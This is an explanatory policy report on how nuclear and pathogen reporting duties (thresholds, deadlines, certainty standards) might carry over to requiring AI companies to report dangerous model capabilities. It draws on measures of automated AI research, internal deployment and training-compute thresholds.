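# Reporting thresholds in nuclear and pathogen oversight, and whether they can trigger the reporting of dangerous AI capabilities

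## How a duty to report danger is built

Nuclear operators, states that hold nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must by law report certain facts to a government or an international body within a certain time. Some of these reporting duties are more than fifty years old. The duties cover losses and accidents, but also quantities of material, building plans and laboratory results. Lawmakers have more recently begun to write similar duties for companies that develop advanced AI, but there is much less agreement on which facts those companies should report.

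A reporting duty is hard to apply when the danger develops gradually. Suppose AI systems do a growing share of a company's research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next (AI-accelerated development). At some point the company's newest, unreleased model acquires a catastrophic capability, meaning that it can cause, or substantially help someone cause, mass casualties or comparable harm. What fact obliges the company to tell a government, and when? There may have been no leak, breakdown or loss to report, and the model's test scores may have risen gradually, with no single day on which it became dangerous.

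### Six elements

A trigger is the observable fact that, once present, obliges someone to report. It is one part of a larger design, and the other parts are easiest to see in three established texts. Two are sets of US regulations: the eCFR's *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, on nuclear material, and the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, on pathogens (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations). The third, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is the model for the agreements under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Between them they illustrate all six elements of a reporting duty:

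1. The thing observed: a laboratory finds that a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on the US control list, has gone missing.
2. The threshold, meaning the level of a measured quantity at which a trigger takes effect: one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or contained uranium-235 in a licensed operator's possession.
3. The deadline: one hour after that operator discovers a loss or theft.
4. Who reports to whom: the laboratory tells the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS).
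5. How sure the reporter must be: a state reports to the IAEA if it believes there "is or may have been" a loss above an agreed limit.
6. What the report sets in motion: the IAEA may then make a special inspection to verify what the state has told it.

These elements constrain one another. A laboratory that must report at once cannot report much, so the pathogen rules require an immediate call with an estimate of the quantity lost, then a completed form within seven days. Regulators can also create a tiered duty, whose terms vary with severity. US police who seize Ebola virus or botulinum neurotoxin must report it within 24 hours, but they have seven days for most other agents on the list.

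The fifth element, how certain a reporter must be, gets less attention than deadlines, but it may matter more for AI because test results on a model are often ambiguous. The nuclear and pathogen rules don't let reporters wait for proof. Nuclear licensees must report a suspected theft when there is "reason to believe" that someone has committed or attempted it, under the security rules in the eCFR. A laboratory should report a possible theft, loss or release even if it is unsure whether one took place, according to HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general. This leads to some false alarms, which a regulator can handle more easily when a report prompts a phone call or an inspection than when it prompts a shutdown.

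### Four kinds of trigger

An amount trigger creates a duty to report when someone holds, uses or loses a listed quantity. For example, a US licensee that has had one gram of plutonium at one place must file regular material balance reports, even if there is no sign that anything has gone wrong. An incident trigger creates the duty when something goes wrong, such as when a laboratory discovers that a pathogen has escaped the primary barriers of its containment area.

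A plan trigger requires someone to report intended work before it begins. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a state provides preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it. A result trigger requires a report when work produces a specified finding, whether or not anyone expected it. US rules allow a laboratory to apply to have a weakened strain excluded from the select agent controls, but the controls apply again if someone later manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence.

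That last rule is the most similar to the AI problem, since it is triggered by a change in what a thing can do, but the match is imperfect. The change in the strain brings back a whole set of controls, not just reporting. It also follows a deliberate manipulation of one organism in one laboratory, whereas a model's abilities can rise through many small changes that different people or AI agents make for unrelated reasons.

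The kinds also overlap. The operator of a uranium enrichment plant must report unauthorized production of enriched uranium within one hour of discovering it. One could call that an incident, because the plant has departed from its licence, or a result, because the process has yielded a specified product. The label matters less than what someone has to check, which here is a measured level of enrichment. Regulators exempt a set of centrifuges from the one-hour rule on excess enrichment while it starts up, for at most 24 hours, because the process has not yet settled.

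### The nuclear and pathogen regimes

Nuclear reporting and biosecurity reporting each include at least three systems, which differ in who reports and which dangers they cover.

| Regime | Danger | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| International nuclear safeguards | A state diverts civil material to weapons | The state | IAEA |
| National control of nuclear material | Loss or theft | The licensed operator | National regulator |
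| Reactor safety | Accident or radioactive release | The plant operator; the state, if the release may cross a border | National regulator; IAEA and affected states |
| Control of listed pathogens (US) | Theft, loss or escape | The laboratory | CDC or APHIS, and police after a theft or loss |
| Review of risky experiments (US) | Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous | The researcher and the institution | Institutional committee, funder, federal reviewers |
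| International outbreak notification | Disease that spreads between countries | The state | World Health Organization |

Under international safeguards, the state reports on its own nuclear material, even though it is also the party that might divert it. The stated aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. The state sends the IAEA regular accounts of its material, and a special report without delay when it suspects a loss. National controls address a different risk, that an employee or an outsider will steal material from an operator who wants to keep it. In the United States, the operator reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

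The national and international systems are linked. When a US facility is under IAEA safeguards, the NRC's *Special reports* rule requires the operator to telephone the commission immediately about any loss above the limits in its licence, and the government deals with the IAEA. An AI company would be in the operator's position, so the national rules are a better guide to its duties than the international ones. But the company would also resemble a state under safeguards, because it would be reporting on its own conduct and might prefer to keep it secret.

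Reactor safety concerns how equipment and physical processes behave, whether or not anyone intends harm. Operators report to the national regulator, and a convention from 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, requires states to notify one another and the IAEA of accidents whose effects may cross a border. A single rule can serve both safety and material control. Under the NRC's *Reports of accidental criticality or loss of special nuclear material*, the operator of a spent-fuel store has one hour to report either an unintended chain reaction or missing material.

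Pathogen oversight controls select agents by listing them. The health department's rules have 44 entries, from the plant toxin abrin to Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, so a laboratory that knows what it holds can tell whether the rules apply. Each registered institution also designates a Responsible Official with the authority to ensure that it complies, so the duty falls on an identifiable person.

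The review of risky experiments covers what researchers intend to do with a pathogen. It applies to dual-use research of concern, which is life-science work that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Some of this review falls under the select agent rules, which require a laboratory to get the health secretary's approval before it gives certain agents drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally. The rest runs mostly through research funding, and it changed in 2026, when the government withdrew support from what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gain-of-function work gives a pathogen new properties, such as easier spread.

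A Chinese-language account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. Researchers and universities must themselves identify work that could produce a seriously harmful agent, and must weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. An independent board takes over the review from the funding agencies, and seven categories of experiment cannot receive federal funds. The policy does not cover privately funded work, which the government would need a new law to regulate. Local biosafety committees also oversee research at each institution. The NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, proposes in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to strengthen these committees and to extend its biosafety rules to all biohazards.

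Outbreak notification starts with disease in a population, whatever its origin. Under the International Health Regulations, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces in part with the latest amendments, a state must assess events on its territory and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment if an event "may constitute" an international emergency. The WHO's Director-General, rather than the state, decides whether it is one. If a state has too little information to complete the assessment, the old rule was that it "may" keep the WHO advised; the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should". States therefore have a non-mandatory way to report doubtful cases, and an early, inconclusive sign of a dangerous AI capability would be such a case.

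### Capability thresholds, evaluations and internal deployment

AI developers and regulators use "capability" to mean something a model can do, such as find an unknown flaw in widely used software. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer or a law requires further action. One example is the ability to give a person with ordinary biology training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines capability thresholds by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, and keeps the term "red lines" for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For reporting, a definition based on abilities alone is more useful, because a company that may count its own safeguards before deciding whether it has crossed a threshold has an easy reason to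 stay silent.

An evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, score its answers and compare the scores with a standard, often human experts' performance. The scores depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and additional training that testers use to bring out the model's abilities. A poor score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak test. The mass of a plutonium sample, by contrast, does not depend on how carefully the operator weighs it.

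Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. This use is easy to overlook. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts when a company should check whether a system exceeds a threshold, and offered six options: before training, during training, before deployment, after deployment, at regular intervals and whenever a new version comes out. They did not list the start of internal use as a separate option.

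Most of the 166 experts surveyed agreed that a company should disclose a breached threshold publicly and inform key stakeholders. This is decent evidence that the principle of reporting is uncontroversial, though the survey dates from autumn 2024 and its questions presupposed that thresholds were worth having. The experts agreed far less on how to set the thresholds. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, as well as harms and near misses. They pointed out that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. It would therefore not include an unreleased model that had hurt nobody.

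### What a trigger needs if it is to transfer

A trigger from nuclear or pathogen oversight is useful for reporting dangerous AI capabilities only if the person who must report can observe it and the report comes early enough for someone to act.

Many reporting deadlines run from discovery. A nuclear operator's one-hour deadline begins when the operator notices the loss, which may be months after the theft. Regulators narrow that gap by also requiring operators to check. Under the eCFR, even modest holders of nuclear material, those with more than 350 grams, must take a physical inventory at least every twelve months. A rule that obliged AI companies to report a dangerous capability "upon discovery", with no duty to test, would reward the company that tested least. Vague wording also weakens a reporting rule. According to 虎嗅网, scientists complained that they could not easily tell in advance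 whether an experiment would break the 2026 pathogen policy, and the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours strict oversight, thought the policy might prove too loose or too tight in practice.

The other property is lead time, the interval between a report and the point at which the reported danger becomes usable. The IAEA estimates a similar interval for nuclear material. It puts the time needed to turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components at seven to ten days, and the time for low-enriched uranium at three to twelve months. Both figures assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the bomb's other parts are ready. A state has until 30 days after the end of the month to make a routine report of a change in its inventory, so the report can arrive about 60 days after the event. That is fast enough for low-enriched uranium but too late for plutonium metal, for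 which safeguards must rely on special reports and frequent inspection.

A trained model has no obvious counterpart to conversion time. Outsiders may not be able to use it until the company releases it or someone steals it, so a report made before then could still give weeks or months of warning. But the company's own staff and AI agents can use the model's capabilities from the day internal deployment begins, so a report on the finished model gives almost no warning of dangers that arise inside the company. Earlier warning would have to come from something the company can observe during the research and training that produce the capability.

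## How automated research raises AI capability, and what can be observed of it

AI companies improve their models by repeating a cycle. Researchers think of a change, such as a new training method, and write code to try it. They write evaluations to judge the result, run experiments, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add whatever works to the next main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly this process and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

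AI-accelerated development begins when an AI company's own models take over some of its research work. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, lets each researcher test more ideas. Some of those ideas improve the next model or the tools around it, and the next model can then do tasks that the last one could not do. The company can repeat this cycle many times between public releases, so outsiders see little of it.

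### Which parts of the loop AI now does

Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI used these categories to sort the output of its researchers' agents. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were producing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but very little of their output was high-level planning. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

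An experiment from July 2026, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on it. The papers' original authors then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also gives "No" as the early answer from a separate evaluation.

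Even so, the loop may already have sped up some research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its risks from automated research were under control. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times faster, the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times faster, or 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8). Even instant coding could only double the pace, until agents took over some of the other half. The same limit applies to code output, according to a discussion of an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher. If the other work is a strict bottleneck, a company that writes far more than twice as much code is probably writing code of less value. Reports of large increases in code output therefore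 overstate the gain in research speed.

### Gains without a new large training run

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process reinforces the approaches that work. A company can repeat or extend the second stage without redoing the first.

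A model's capability can rise a lot with almost no change in its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures together with its capability index, a single score that combines many tests. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1.

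A developer can also get more from a model after training. It can let the model do more computation on each problem. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes companies doing this as returns from pretraining seemed to weaken. The developer can also supply better prompts and tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by researchers working with Apollo Research, gives separate forecasts of agents' test scores for low and high elicitation. Finally, the developer can run many copies of the model together. OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers have four or more agents working at once, including agents started by other agents.

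Better algorithms also raise capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), expects progress to speed up as AI does more algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. This complicates a reporting duty, because a model may pass its tests in March and become dangerous in May, without any further training, because an engineer connected it to better tools.

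### Measurements of research automation

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices it charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the humans worked. In a separate account of agents across the company, OpenAI reported that median use in the research department in June was 56 times its November 2025 level.

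Such figures measure how much AI labour a company uses, but not what that labour achieves. An agent that works all night on a bug without fixing it still adds to the total. OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter. In August this number reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of computing had grown over the same period and could explain part of the rise.

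Success on researchers' own tasks is more informative. OpenAI published a second post on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

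For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system classify the sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate progress if they delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid what agents do badly. Such changes in delegation probably can't explain a doubling in seven months, but they could easily explain a change of a few points from one month to the next.

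A company's own label for its progress is even less reliable. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system can receive. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI now aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and a law that required a report on that milestone would let the company decide when it had reached it.

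Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers other quantities, namely the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company included computing partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. Anthropic's earlier evidence, a survey of its own staff, was weaker. METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk, given the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds them up.

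A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. METR's research notes page, *Notas de investigación*, describes a pilot in November 2026 that randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight working hours to make the same program run faster. Since only the model differs, a gap between the groups can't come from extra staff or computing. But the trial covers only one task, and companies would have to repeat it with every new model.

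### Task length, loss and capability indexes

The best-known measure of the model itself is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent will complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. METR estimates the time horizon from more than a hundred software tasks.

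METR's time-horizon estimates have large errors. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%. METR (2026) also acknowledged that revising its task set in January slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models, which are near the limit of what the tasks can test. METR's position as of 20 November is the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

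Pretraining loss is more precise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures in November and proposed that each developer set limits, based partly on loss, that it would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and a developer can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across companies.

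| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness | When taken | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success on staff tasks (OpenAI) | Share of delegated work that agents finish | AI grading; staff choose the tasks | Continuously, from work records | OpenAI; the public when it publishes |
| Agent spending and running time (OpenAI) | Quantity of AI labour | No information on results | Daily | OpenAI; the public when it publishes |
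| Staff survey (Anthropic) | Researchers' own estimates | Small sample, poor calibration | Occasionally | Anthropic; METR and the public in summary |
| Time horizon (METR) | Length of software task an agent can finish | Too few hard tasks; uncertain human times | When METR tests a new public model | Everyone |
| Pretraining loss (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Text prediction before reinforcement learning | Omits later training | During and after pretraining | The developer; the public since late 2026 |
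| Capability index (Epoch AI, Anthropic) | Average performance over many tests | No fixed unit; hides single skills | With each model | Everyone for public models; the developer for internal ones |

Outsiders have the least access to the measurements that a company can make most often. METR noted that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. Until such arrangements are common, a government that wanted these figures would have to require the company to send them.

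### The speed of research and the level of danger

These quantities mostly measure how fast a company is moving or how good its models are on average. None of them measures whether a model can do a particular catastrophic thing, which is what a duty to report danger depends on. Suppose a model is 10 points below a dangerous level on some scale, and the company's models gain 10 points a year. They will reach that level in a year, or in six months if research doubles in speed. But a company that knows only how fast its models are improving can't tell when they will reach the level, or whether they have already passed it.

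Automated research is probably most closely linked to cyberattack capability, since an agent that can write and debug research software has many of the skills needed to find flaws in other people's software. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its own safety framework. That same summer, the running time of OpenAI's agents overtook human labour. The timing doesn't prove that faster research produced the capability, though better coding would plausibly lead to both.

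There is less evidence for biology. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on skills whose results are harder to verify. A company could therefore automate much of its software work without an equal rise in its models' ability to help someone make a pathogen.

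OpenAI's response to Astra also shows that research can keep its pace while work on a dangerous model slows. In the week after the company moved Astra into more secure research environments, the computing it allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it tracked fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the change would have been hard to notice from total computing.

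Observers also disagree about how much of the recent progress automation explains. METR assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, and many readers took a sharp upturn in the capability of Anthropic's models as a sign that coding agents were speeding up their own development. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times, there is no further acceleration to attribute to agents.

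This is a serious objection to inferring automation from a capability curve, although it leaves open whether agents helped Anthropic make the change. It also doesn't weaken the direct evidence that agents complete more research tasks than they did in March. For a reporting rule, faster research is a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities more often, but it is weak evidence that a model already has one.

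### Internal use before disclosure

Anthropic used Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models of early 2026, internally for at least six weeks before disclosing it. A routine nuclear inventory report can take roughly 60 days to arrive, so a report on the model that followed the same schedule could have reached a government after the public announcement.

Longer gaps are possible. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts Kaplan published on 4 December include three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. At least three months therefore passed between the August model and the charts' publication. The dates do not show how much Anthropic's staff used each model, and a model that has only been tested can do less than one that hundreds of researchers have connected to the company's systems. Still, the November model scored well above Fable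 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. METR's regular time-horizon figures cover only public models, so they lag behind the company's internal development.

Usage records can sometimes reveal an internal deployment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that OpenAI's agent spending jumped in late July because its researchers had just got access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself would know the date, since a company's access logs clearly show when internal use began. The start of internal use is much easier to date than the arrival of a capability.

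### Gradual and abrupt growth

If dangerous capabilities grow smoothly, a company can forecast them and report them before they arrive. There is decent evidence that average capability grows smoothly. On Epoch AI's capability index, nostalgebraist finds that the best score has risen at a roughly constant rate on each side of the 2024 break. Developers can predict loss well enough to use it in planning. Apollo Research relied on similar regularities in its forecasts. It projected a general rating of chatbots from their release dates, then used that rating to estimate how agents would score on tests of programming, hacking and AI research.

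The trend has broken before, however. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, that October. Someone extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected the next two years' progress to take nearly four years. The cause seems to have been a new kind of training, which a developer knows about before outsiders do. Forecasts are probably most reliable while a company's methods stay the same, and automated research makes those methods more likely to change.

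An unexpected jump can also come from a method that looked unimportant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient. A company that had tried it only in small experiments would be surprised by how much it improved the large model. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, in which case such gains shouldn't build up unnoticed for long.

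A single skill can also improve suddenly while the average across skills rises smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes fifty consecutive steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Steady improvement on each step has taken the model from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, which makes the rise less steep. But this also means that a tool for catching errors could produce the same jump without any change to the model.

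Whether growth looks abrupt thus depends partly on the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, points out that AI capability has no unit that, like the degree Celsius, means the same amount everywhere on the scale. A small increase in a benchmark score can correspond to a large increase in what a model can do, or the reverse. This weakens confident claims on both sides, including the claim that a smooth index rules out surprises.

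The fifty-step example suggests that a developer should score the separate steps of an attack and also record completed attacks. The number of completed attacks will stay close to zero until shortly before the model becomes dangerous, so a report based on that number alone will come late. Scoring the steps lets the developer see the success rate per step rise from 90% to 95% while the model still fails at nearly every full attack.

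## Thresholds set by amount: fissile material, toxins and training compute

Nuclear law sets thresholds by amount, which an operator can check by weighing the material, but each listed quantity rests on an assumption about who might misuse the material and how long they would need. AI capability has no natural unit, but AI law already has a threshold based on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

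### The significant quantity

International safeguards measure nuclear material in units called significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of a material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for material lost in conversion and manufacturing, and it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA also estimates a conversion time for each form of material, which is how long it would take to turn that form into finished bomb components.

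| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
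| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The amounts are based mostly on physics. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a bomb-maker would need tonnes of it. The times rest on a judgement that the opponent has already rehearsed the process, for instance with substitute materials, and they exclude transport and the final assembly of the bomb. The IAEA uses these times to decide how soon it must be able to detect a diversion. Eight kilograms of plutonium is one significant quantity whether in spent fuel or in metal ingots, although the metal leaves far less time to act.

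Some critics think the amounts are much too high. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less. They called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is not a safe lower limit for a state with experienced designers. The 8 kg figure is easier to defend as an estimate for a state that is building its first bomb and wastes some material in the process. A much lower figure would also be hard to enforce, since large plants can't measure their material precisely enough to notice one missing kilogram.

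Anyone who sets a threshold for AI must likewise decide which kind of user to assume, because a model that adds little to the work of an expert team may be decisive for a novice.

A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, such as gram quantities inside instruments. Safeguards apply again if the state later processes or stores the exempt material together with safeguarded material. Without this rule, a state could assemble a significant quantity from many exempt pieces. A compute threshold for AI needs a similar rule, because a developer can train one model in several runs or merge several models into one.

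### Why 20% enrichment is most of the way to 90%

The danger of uranium depends on its weight and its enrichment, the share that is uranium-235. Enrichment is continuous, so regulators had to choose where to divide low from high. They chose 20%, which on that scale looks less than a quarter of the way to the 90% or so that weapon designers prefer.

A better measure of progress is separative work, the effort that an enrichment plant puts into separating isotopes. Engineers count it in separative work units, or SWU. They first assign a value to uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

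V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted waste, called tails. The work it must do is

W = P · V(x_P) + T · V(x_T) − F · V(x_F)

where x_P, x_T and x_F are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 must balance in the same way.

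If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the tails are at 0.3%, each kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU. The table shows how much of that work the plant has done at each stage. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year producing one significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90% uranium.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium remaining per final kilogram | Share of the work done | Time left |
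|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% | 218 kg | 0% | 391 days |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% | 113 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 37 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 9 days |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% | 0 days |

Enriching uranium to 20% takes nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the effort goes into removing unwanted uranium, and most of that uranium is removed early. For each kilogram of final product, the plant discards about 214 kg on the way to 20% and less than 4 kg more between 20% and 90%. Real intervals would be longer, because the plant needs time to rearrange its equipment and convert the product into metal.

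A threshold belongs just before the remaining time drops sharply, and exactly where depends on how quickly a government can act. Thirty-seven days may be enough to send inspectors and call an emergency meeting. A government that needed three months to respond would want a warning at 5% enrichment, the level of civil reactor fuel, and would have to accept many reports about harmless fuel.

AI test scores pose the same problem, but there is no formula for calculating how far a model is from being dangerous. A model that scores 20% on a test of cyberattack skills could be years away or one training run away. Developers can estimate the distance only from how quickly earlier models' scores rose, which is weaker evidence than a physical law.

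### Toxins by weight, living agents by name

Pathogen rules set thresholds by amount for only some dangers, including toxins, which are poisons made by organisms. A toxin does not reproduce, so the quantity someone holds limits the harm they can do with it. The US select agent regulations therefore exempt a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) who holds no more than 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 mg of ricin or 10,000 mg of the fungal toxin T-2.

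The limit applies to the total that one investigator controls at any time. An investigator therefore can't avoid it by dividing a stock between freezers, but two investigators in the same building can each hold an exempt amount. The regulations partly make up for this by requiring anyone who transfers an exempt amount, however small, to check that the recipient has a legitimate need for it and to report suspicious activity to the CDC.

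The regulations exempt no amount of Ebola virus. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so regulators list such agents by name, whatever the amount held. The regulations also cover genetic material that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses, since someone could use it to make the virus without possessing a sample.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a developer stores as a file, are more like a virus than a toxin, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand more at almost no cost. A company therefore loses control of the model if even one copy gets out. But the weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips, and the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once. A thief with a single rack of chips can run far fewer copies than the company can. That limit matters little for dangers that need only one capable assistant,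 such as help with making a pathogen, but much more for dangers that need thousands of agents working together.

Although model weights resemble replicating agents, a list of names would work badly for them. Regulators have had decades to study Ebola virus, which changes slowly. A new model has no such history, and by the time a regulator had examined and listed it, the developer might have used it for months and trained its successor.

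AI law mostly avoids this difficulty by measuring the work that goes into making a model, so training compute is closer to separative work than to kilograms of uranium. But while a plant can make the same amount of enriched uranium with 1,000 separative work units (SWU) every year, developers keep learning to make better models with the same compute.

### Training compute in law

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission, present two methods of estimating training compute. A developer can calculate it from the hardware used and how long it runs. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A developer can also estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the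 number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). By this rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens also takes about 10^25 operations.

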